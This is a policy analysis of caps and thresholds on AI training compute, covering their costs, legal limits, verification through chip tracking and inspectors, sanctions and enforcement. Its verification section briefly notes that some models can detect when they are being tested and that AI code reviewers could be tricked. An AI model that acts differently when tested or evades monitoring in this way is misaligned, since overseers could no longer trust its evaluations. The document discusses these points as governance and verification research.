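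In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler discuss Hooker's essay only briefly, saying that it lacks nuance about what thresholds can and should do. Their argument for using compute as a first filter supports a reporting duty well, but it does not support a compute cap, because a cap has no later test to correct its mistakes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), researchers increasingly see training thresholds as a useful first screen but think inference needs separate rules.

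### Lowering the threshold over time

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. To keep allowing the same capability, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 / r^t after t years, where r is the factor by which methods improve each year. If r is 3, the cap would fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years. If r is 10, it would fall to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could exceed in a few days at most. Lowering the cap preserves its meaning, but enforcing it would eventually require inspectors to look for individual chips.

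A fixed schedule for lowering the cap also requires a guess about how fast training methods will improve. If governments lowered the cap threefold a year while methods improved tenfold a year, permitted models would gain the equivalent of an elevenfold increase in compute over two years. If governments assumed tenfold improvement a year and the true figure was twofold, the cap would be 25 times stricter than intended after two years.

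The AI Act lets the Commission decide when to change its thresholds to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think including hardware may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies reach a threshold, but they do not make a model trained with a given number of operations any more dangerous.

Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a trigger threshold. Regulators may learn that the models it covers are harmless, society may get better at defending itself, or so many small developers may cross the threshold that oversight becomes too expensive. MIRI's draft agreement lets members change the cap after the agreement takes effect. The cost of oversight would be a poor reason to raise that cap, though, if the aim is to prevent a permanent catastrophe.

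A threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. Hooker would examine roughly the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on several measures of risk, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This would give regulators a predictable amount of work and spare them constant arguments about where to set the threshold.

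Neither method would work well for a cap. If every model became more dangerous, Hooker's method would still select the same share of them. A limit tied to the largest training run would stop changing once the cap had stopped runs from growing, even as better training methods made each run more powerful.

### Measuring more than training compute

"Effective compute" is meant to account for better methods by counting the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older ones. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but performs like an older one that took 10^25 would count as 10^25. This would account for better algorithms and, depending on the performance test, distillation too.

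A model's effective compute depends on which older method it is compared with and at what level of performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Two authorities could therefore give the same model very different scores. Effective compute is also known only after training, and a developer could make a model do badly on the test used to measure it. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

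Governments can also add criteria based on capability, as the AI Act already allows. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP could still count as posing systemic risk if benchmarks showed it was capable enough. This closes an important gap in a trigger threshold, but the criteria can only be applied once the model exists, so they cannot replace a limit on training.

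For models that rely on long reasoning, Ord suggests a compromise threshold that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower level, such as 10^24, that have been trained to make good use of extra inference. Regulators could apply this rule before release, but they would have to decide what counts as such training, and Ord accepts that the rule would be more complicated and less clear. A limit on inference itself would be even harder to apply, because it would depend on how each user ran the model.

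### Slowing the research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, so that models trained at the cap improve more slowly.

Even partly successful restrictions would help. If they cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a cap would take nearly six years to weaken tenfold instead of about two. Cutting the gain from a factor of 10 to 3 would add only about a year. A given reduction in the rate tends to add more time when progress is already slow.

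Restrictions of this kind would not stop developers from using methods they already know but have not yet combined. The restrictions might also miss much of the progress if Epoch AI is right that most of it comes from better data. Companies spend billions of dollars collecting, filtering and writing examples, and much of this is ordinary work rather than research. An official enforcing the agreement would have to decide whether a better set of chemistry exercises is a harmless improvement to a tutoring program or a forbidden way to train a more capable model.

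## What would the limits cost research and commerce?

A trigger threshold mostly takes up developers' staff time, a small expense for any company rich enough to reach today's highest legal thresholds. A cap deprives everyone of the models it forbids. The size of that loss depends on where the cap is, what the authorities exempt, and how much better the forbidden models would have been.

### Reporting and testing

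In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed reporting rules under President Biden's executive order, but it never finalised them. It expected at most 15 companies to pass the thresholds and estimated the total work at about 5,000 hours, or about 333 per company. If an hour costs $150, that is $50,000 per company. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so the paperwork would have added less than 0.1% to the cost of one such run.

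Official estimates like this one may be too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* describes a test in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, acting as compliance officers, estimated the hours needed for the bureau's rule and for new privacy rules in California. All three predicted much higher costs than the official sources did. This is weak evidence, since chatbots may all tend to overestimate. But even if the bureau's figure was ten times too low, the paperwork would have cost less than 1% of such a training run.

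Reporting is also the cheapest duty. The EU's rules for models above 10^25 FLOP require testing and protection against theft as well, and a safety problem found late can delay a release. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares the cost of an earlier draft of the EU's duties with the total investment in each model. This comparison is sensible because much of the cost doesn't depend on the model's size. If a developer needs ten people for compliance at $300,000 a year each, a year of their work costs $3 million, which is about 4% of the cost of a $70 million training run but three times the cost of a $1 million one.

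Lawmakers have therefore tried to spare small developers and universities. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York defines large developers by the same $500 million revenue threshold as California and exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. The EU exempts free, openly released models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

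A revenue test can miss a start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a very capable model before it sells anything. The test is still a reasonable way to decide how much paperwork each company must do. It would make no sense for a cap, because a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### How many models and companies

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers, including Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed that threshold. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

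The European Commission says that only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk. This is compatible with Epoch AI's count, which includes developers that have since stopped competing.

The number will grow quickly if training runs do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP in three scenarios:

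| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models by 2027 | Models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These figures leave out obscure models and count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so the totals are lower than the number of models an authority might have to deal with. But many of the models will come from the same few companies, which can reuse most of their safety procedures.

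In the median scenario, a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover only 11 of the notable models released in 2030. But it would no longer cover models like today's best.

### Who a cap would stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The table below compares the caps, assuming that cost is proportional to compute. Its third column also assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

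| Cap | Cost of a run at the cap | Time on eight H100s | Who could no longer train as they do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 36 days | Many university groups and small companies |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 10 years | Builders of the largest scientific and public models, most leading open-model developers, and all the frontier companies |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | About 1,000 years | The richest AI companies |

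None of these caps would affect hobbyists much, because they mostly adapt models that others have trained. Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/2,000 of the lowest cap in the table.

The limits would affect universities more than the price of a training run suggests, because some universities can use national supercomputers. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model meant to serve the public. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than MIRI's cap would have allowed.

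Most scientific models are much smaller, but two well-known biology models are over that cap too:

| Model | What it does | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shapes of proteins | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| GraphCast | Forecasts the weather | 10^22 FLOP |
| ESM3, largest version | Helps design new proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Evo 2, largest version | Analyses and writes DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

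AlphaFold 2, which helped win its lead creators a Nobel Prize, was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute MIRI would allow. MIRI's limit would rule out the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 but allow smaller ones, and it is not clear how much that would matter. ESM3's developers got their best-known result, a fluorescent protein very unlike any found in nature, from a version with 7 billion parameters rather than the largest, which has 98 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP, so a cap at that level would not have affected any it knew of.

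An exemption for scientific training runs could also do harm in biology. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data because they worried that someone might use the model to design a dangerous virus. An authority that exempted every scientific run would still have to check for such precautions.

Developers of open models would be unable to build successors. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025. Of those, 50 to 100 were above 10^24, which leaves roughly 220 to 270 between the two levels. MIRI's proposal would have required approval for each of these, but would not have banned them.

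The approval process would delay a company that wants a better translation model. It would be close to a ban for a researcher whose whole project is to try a new training method, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets monitored runs use only methods on an official list.

### What would stay legal

MIRI's draft would let people keep using the AI they already have, and companies could keep selling access to existing versions of ChatGPT and similar products. It would also permit research in areas such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body in charge could exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests from the cap, unless the United States or China objected.

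So ESM3 might well qualify for an exemption. But general-purpose models can also be useful in medicine. A company could describe one as a medical assistant, and officials would have to judge its real purpose from its data and design.

Existing models would slowly go out of date. For Llama 3.1 405B, the draft's limit on further training comes to about 41 billion tokens, or 0.3% of its original training data. That is plenty to cover a few years of news and new medical guidelines, but probably not enough for a large gain in general ability.

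Data center owners would have to update a register of their chips every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until somebody certified its destruction, and nobody could resell its parts without permission. These rules would apply well beyond AI companies, because the draft's definition of a monitored cluster covers every supercomputer, including those that universities use for physics. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, they could order its owner to switch it off.

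That last power may be the largest commercial risk in the draft. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to be able to tell training from ordinary use, partly because training requires much faster connections between chips. If they are wrong, the agreement would take away services that people already rely on, as well as future ones.

### Investment in better models

AI companies are spending on the assumption that their models will keep improving. In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment in the largest training cluster roughly triples each year until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the largest models in 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when the report was written. The report lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

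Under a cap, this investment would keep some of its value, because owners could still rent out their chips to run existing models. But if customers could choose among several models that nobody was allowed to improve, sellers would have to compete on price. Prices would probably fall towards the cost of running the models, leaving little profit, and shareholders who had paid for years of growth would lose heavily.

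Part of the shareholders' loss would be a gain for customers, who would pay less for the same service, so the loss to society would be smaller than the fall in share prices. The social loss would consist of the benefits better models would have brought, plus whatever the companies had spent on buildings and chips that were no longer needed.

Governments might also have to pay compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could move chips to monitored sites using the Fifth Amendment, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays a fair price. They would leave large data centers in private hands, so most owners would keep their chips but be supervised. Those owners might still argue that permanently banning a chip's most profitable use amounts to taking it.

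### Economic models of stopping

The economist Charles Jones set out the basic trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance each year of human extinction. Society chooses how long to go on using AI before it stops, after which incomes stay where they are and the risk disappears. With g for the growth rate and δ for the yearly risk, society should continue as long as

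v < g / δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. With his numbers g/δ is 10, which is higher than v, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, they value extra income less and staying alive more, so v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Economists describe this with a number called γ, which is higher when it loses value faster:

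| γ | Years of AI use before stopping | Growth in income | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and society should not start at all. The model is therefore very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. It also leaves out anything people might learn about making AI safer, which is the main reason to pause instead of stopping for good.

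Jones found that if AI also halved death rates, the people in his model would accept a much larger chance of extinction than the table shows for the higher values of γ. Extra years of life are a much stronger reason to risk one's life than extra income is.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about superintelligence, considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. Since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

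Bostrom's case for speed is stronger the more deaths AI would prevent. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent one death in twenty, a reduction of about 0.04 points is enough. The case for speed therefore depends on medical progress far beyond better diagnosis or a few new drugs. It is weaker still if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

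In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. He adds that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

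This suggests that even an expensive cap could be worthwhile, but only if it removes the risk. A cap that cost 4% of output and just moved the dangerous training runs to another country would be far from worth its cost.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) without assuming extinction. In their model, society learns over time how harmful a new technology is, and a company that has adopted it cannot always switch back. The best policy is to adopt it gradually at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a more promising technology should spread more slowly. But the model is about use, so it supports restricting use in the riskiest industries at least as well as it supports a cap on training.

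These papers help estimate the cost C in the earlier test for a precursor limit, p × L > C. They aren't enough to determine whether a cap at 10^24 FLOP passes the test, because none of them includes an estimate of how much growth or medical progress would come from models above that level.

### Licences, secrecy and the US Constitution

Under limits on research, scientists could no longer freely publish and teach, a cost that these models don't include. US courts might strike down such limits. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a licensing system for AI models and a system for classifying AI research. Scher also helped write MIRI's draft agreement, so he has reason to look for policies that could work.

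They think licensing is on fairly firm legal ground. A court would probably treat the algorithms used to build a model as speech protected by the First Amendment, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The closest case is Daniel Bernstein's suit over his encryption program, in which a 1996 ruling protected source code as speech. The appeals court distinguished code that programmers read from the version that only instructs a machine, and weights are closer to the latter. The case never produced a binding precedent, so the question is still open.

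Even where the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing if developers have fair procedures and can appeal. They expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for regulations of major economic importance, so an agency could not set up a licensing system under existing statutes. Rule-making is also so slow that a rule might be out of date before it took effect.

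Classifying research would be much harder to defend. An order that stops somebody from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The nuclear secrecy laws are the closest model, but the courts have never settled whether those laws can bind private researchers who work out restricted information on their own.

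Limits on precursors would have particular trouble meeting this test, because the earlier the government intervenes, the harder it is to argue that the harm is immediate. Such limits are meant to apply before anyone can point to a dangerous system, and a paper on more efficient training would contribute to one only after many further steps.

A compute cap falls somewhere between secrecy and licensing. It should be easier to defend than secrecy because it restricts running a machine rather than publishing an idea. But unlike under a licensing system, a developer could not get permission to exceed the cap by proving that its model was safe, so the argument that fair procedures make licensing acceptable does not fully apply.

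Enforcing the research limits would also affect many people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Governments would interview some of them and track where they worked. The draft's notes mention a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research after the Cold War. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each to work on something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, just over 1% of the price of a $200 billion cluster.

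### Concentrated power

People on both sides of this debate worry about who would control the most advanced AI. In interviews with Field and colleagues, this was among the concerns researchers raised most often, along with rapid progress that outsiders cannot see. They were mainly describing a world without limits, where a company automates its own research and keeps the results to itself.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers their plan would give them, such as tracking researchers and gathering chips at known sites. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, the plan would create those powers long before they prevented anything.

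The powers would also be unevenly shared, because the United States and China would each have a veto. If a hospital network in Brazil wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, an inspector from either country could refuse permission, even though neither government answers to Brazilian voters. Both governments would also receive all the information the inspectorate collected.

A cap on training compute would favour companies that had already trained a model above it. New companies could not train a comparable model, although they could use one that had been openly released. Thresholds that only trigger duties would disadvantage new companies much less, since they could meet the duties and still train the model.

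### How reactors and hospitals gave up highly enriched uranium

Civil users of highly enriched uranium have already faced similar limits. By the 1970s, research reactors around the world ran on weapon-grade fuel from the United States or the Soviet Union. Scientists used the reactors to study materials, and companies used some of them to make molybdenum-99, whose decay product doctors inject into patients for tens of millions of scans a year.

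In 1978, the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to fuel enriched to below 20%. A core needs 4.7 times as much uranium at 19.75% enrichment as at 93% to hold the same amount of U-235, and it has little spare room. Engineers therefore had to invent denser fuels and test them for years. In 1988, US regulators approved the fuel that made most of the later conversions possible.

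More than 100 reactors and isotope plants have since converted or shut down. Those that converted often lost some performance because the additional U-238 absorbs neutrons that experiments could have used. Scientists could usually make up for this with better instruments or longer experiments. A few of the most powerful reactors have such compact cores that no existing low-enriched fuel works in them. In early 2016, 74 civil research reactors still used highly enriched uranium, and the expected date for converting the last American ones had slipped into the 2030s.

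Isotope producers resisted for longer because they feared higher costs and interrupted supplies to hospitals. In *Medical Isotope Production without Highly Enriched Uranium* (2009), the US National Academies estimated that conversion would raise costs by less than 10% for at least three of the large producers and hardly affect the price of a scan. The US government offered to pay half the cost of new American production lines, initially up to $25 million per project. The last of the large producers finished converting in 2023, forty-five years after the programme began.

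An unusual exemption in a 1992 law helped by letting foreign reactor operators continue their research until a replacement fuel was ready. The United States could export highly enriched uranium to a reactor only if no suitable low-enriched fuel existed yet, the operator promised to switch when one did, and American engineers were developing one. Congress loosened the rule for isotope producers in 2005 after they lobbied for the change, then passed a law in 2012 to phase out exports to them. Those exports became illegal in January 2022, after the government certified that there were enough isotopes from other sources.

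An AI agreement could copy this by letting the developers of a model like Evo 2 exceed the cap for a stated purpose, if they agreed to switch to a smaller model as soon as one could do the job. Officials would have to define the job beforehand, for example as predicting with a given accuracy which mutations cause disease. Otherwise, the developers could always say that the smaller model was not quite good enough.

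Large training runs are harder to replace safely than bomb-grade uranium. A denser reactor fuel lets scientists do the same research with uranium that nobody can easily turn into a bomb, and it does not help anyone enrich uranium. The obvious substitute for a large training run is a method that gets the same result with less compute, but that method would also let somebody build a more dangerous model under the same cap. MIRI's draft would forbid much of the research needed to find one.

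A safer substitute would have a narrow range of abilities, rather than just needing less compute to train. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts protein shapes very well but can't write a computer program. Developers could build more models like it for medicine, engineering and weather forecasting, and most would probably fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. But nobody has found a narrow replacement for the general assistants that people use for programming, writing and research, and most of the investment depends on those assistants.

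## Could such a limit be agreed, verified and enforced?

Inspectors with physical access to the largest data centers could probably check a high cap on training compute. A cap as low as 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to find almost every sizeable group of AI chips in the world. The more immediate obstacle is political. No government has proposed a compute cap, and the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have mainly discussed warnings, testing and military uses of AI.

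### Finding the chips

Nobody can count FLOP from outside a building, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on keeping track of chips.

New chips are the easiest to track. Inspectors would record each AI chip as it left one of a handful of factories, then follow it to a declared data center. Scher points out that chip manufacturers already know a lot about the designs they produce, and a laboratory can take a finished chip apart to check its performance. Tracking new chips therefore requires cooperation from a few companies and governments, but little new technology.

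Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Customs checks, sales records and site visits would catch some smuggling but not all. Engineers are working on ways to verify remotely what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues say this work is at an early stage and doubt that it would help much if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips people already own. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Governments already use all of these methods for other purposes, but the methods work best on large sites. A data center with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, whereas 16 H100s need about as much power as a small business.

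One might expect old chips to matter less and less as factories make better ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips nobody is watching, not on their share of the total. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 10 million H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that all the chips inspectors cannot find are in one hidden cluster:

| Share of chips accounted for | Missing chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
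|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |

The same inspection system could be good enough for one cap and nearly useless for another. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the chips, they would have most of a year to find a cluster of the missing chips before it reached 10^26 FLOP, but only three days before it reached 10^24. In practice they would have longer, because some of the missing chips would be broken or badly recorded and the rest would be in many different places, but they would not know how much longer.

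Voluntary registration would not solve the problem either. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Each would want to conduct its own search for the other's chips.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found a large site, they need to know what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors permanent physical access. This has a good precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

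Inspectors would mainly need to distinguish the training of new models from the running of finished ones. In a large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange results, while a finished model can run on small groups of chips that work separately. Software can look for such differences in the chips' power draw and memory use. Cloud companies already use comparable tools to detect customers who mine cryptocurrency without permission.

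Those customers do not control the data center, but a government that wanted to cheat might. According to Scher, reliable checks on how chips are used still need a lot of research. Reinforcement learning makes such checks harder, because developers spend much of the computation running a model on practice tasks, which can look like ordinary use.

Inspectors would also review the code for the smaller training runs that the draft would permit, to check that developers used only approved methods. An AI system could do most of this review and report only possible violations to the inspectors, which would help protect trade secrets. The review would also make secret research less useful, because a hidden laboratory with a few chips might discover a better training method but then need a large, monitored cluster to take full advantage of it.

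Scher thinks automated review is difficult because inspectors need to know that it covers all the code, and the AI doing it must be competent and hard to trick. Checking the training data is further from practical, since existing methods for proving which data a developer used are not ready for inspections.

Scher and colleagues hope chips will eventually have tamper-resistant mechanisms on them, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. One such mechanism would let a chip run only approved models. Scher compares this to the digital locks that media companies put on films and software, which have a poor record.

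A cap could start with intrusive but familiar methods, such as counting chips and stationing inspectors at large sites. Governments and companies would more easily accept less intrusive methods, but most of these do not work yet.

### Checking limits on research

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve, so the draft agreement also restricts research. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to verify those restrictions. Eight target secret projects, and twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Five concern the use of declared chips, and the other three are meant to stop dangerous models or knowledge from spreading.

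Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, and governments could start using both immediately. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

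International search warrants would let inspectors follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars a suspected state from refusing a short-notice inspection, but no member has ever requested one, perhaps because members find the procedure too confrontational. If so, an AI treaty would need inspections that governments were more willing to use.

Other mechanisms are cheap but weak. A company could have several employees from different departments sign statements that it was not doing banned research, but a company that was good at cheating would get around this. Lie detectors might give investigators a reason to look further, although scientists have not established that they are reliable.

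Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods do not explain. These tests would measure what people care about, but researchers cannot predict a model's abilities well enough to say which improvements are unexplained, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

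For declared organisations, he favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. Some AI companies already scan requests for prohibited uses, so they could fairly easily add AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scan covered everything.

Scher's main conclusion is that secret data centres are the hardest problem. The only conspicuous physical things AI research needs are chips and the buildings that hold them, and it may need relatively few of them. He therefore expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes.

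The problem would get worse if AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project staffed by hundreds of scientists has hundreds of potential whistleblowers, while one that relied on AI might have only a few. Scher does see one advantage, because close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

He remains uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research. This uncertainty also counts against a low compute cap, because the cap's value over several years depends on those limits. It is a smaller problem for a cap meant to last only a year or two.

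### Sanctions and export controls

Inspectors can only report a violation, so other governments have to respond to it. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, members would refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country exceeded the limit anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans.

Some of the necessary controls already exist. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip that China could buy with a licence, according to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules further, including for overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

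The United States also recruited countries including Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates to sign a declaration that month, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

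An AI treaty could use the same customs officers, licences and lists of suspect buyers as the present export controls, but those controls have a different purpose. Bessent said that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, whereas a cap would require giving it up. China would be asked to help protect a supply chain that the United States now uses against it.

Export controls also weaken as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the delay, the next few years are the best time to negotiate, because both countries still depend on a supply chain that inspectors could monitor.

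Sanctions would work best against smaller countries. They could put far less pressure on the United States or China, so the main penalty if either broke the limit would be that the other resumed training large models. That threat is believable, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

### The use of force

If sanctions failed, Scher and colleagues would let members use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden project. They compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. They do not specify the methods, but the comparison seems to include military ones.

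Attacking a data center to enforce the limit could start a war. If the data center belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, the war might be worse than anything the AI being trained there would have done.

Governments might also attack the wrong building. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. Even a fairly accurate search for hidden data centers would produce many false alarms, because nearly all the buildings searched would contain nothing forbidden. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 buildings, ten of which contain a forbidden cluster. If their method flags 90% of the buildings with a cluster and 1% of those without one, it produces nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. An alarm this unreliable would justify an inspection but not an air strike.

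Using force can also make verification harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

Supporters of a cap reply that failing to enforce it would be worse. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the limit has to apply everywhere. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the limit would be enough to stop a rogue state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike, and should fear a war between countries less than a violation of the ban.

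This reply is reasonable if superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. But a government that believed this would have little reason to build one. The threat of force would mostly target governments that did not believe it, and they would see an attack as ordinary aggression. The threat might still deter them if everyone knew in advance exactly what would provoke an attack. A limit set in FLOP would be clearer than a ban on superintelligence, though nobody should start a war over a disputed compute estimate that may be 30% too high.

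### Slowing down without a cap

Many people who want AI development to slow down have not endorsed a compute cap. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI.

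Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace its progress and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous result, but they would not stop it from training a larger model. Coordinating the pace of AI development could go further and might even lead to a compute cap, but it could break competition law if rival companies arranged it without government approval.

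The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has wider support. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, which signed as an organisation. But the call endorses no particular red line, so a signature is not evidence of support for a compute cap. The campaign presents red lines as the least that rival governments can agree on, and a cap that froze the development of leading models would require much more agreement than that.

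Explicit support for a cap on training compute comes mainly from MIRI, ControlAI and individual writers such as Aguirre, who disagree on its level. A broad coalition supports more oversight, a smaller one supports slowing down, and a much smaller one supports banning training runs above a set number of FLOP.

### What the United Nations has managed

In late November, governments were still far from meeting the Global Call's end-2026 deadline for enforceable red lines. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres, whose term as UN secretary-general ends in December, was then asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within another year.

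In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). His request comes closer than a list of principles to what a treaty needs, but it is not a proposal to cap compute.

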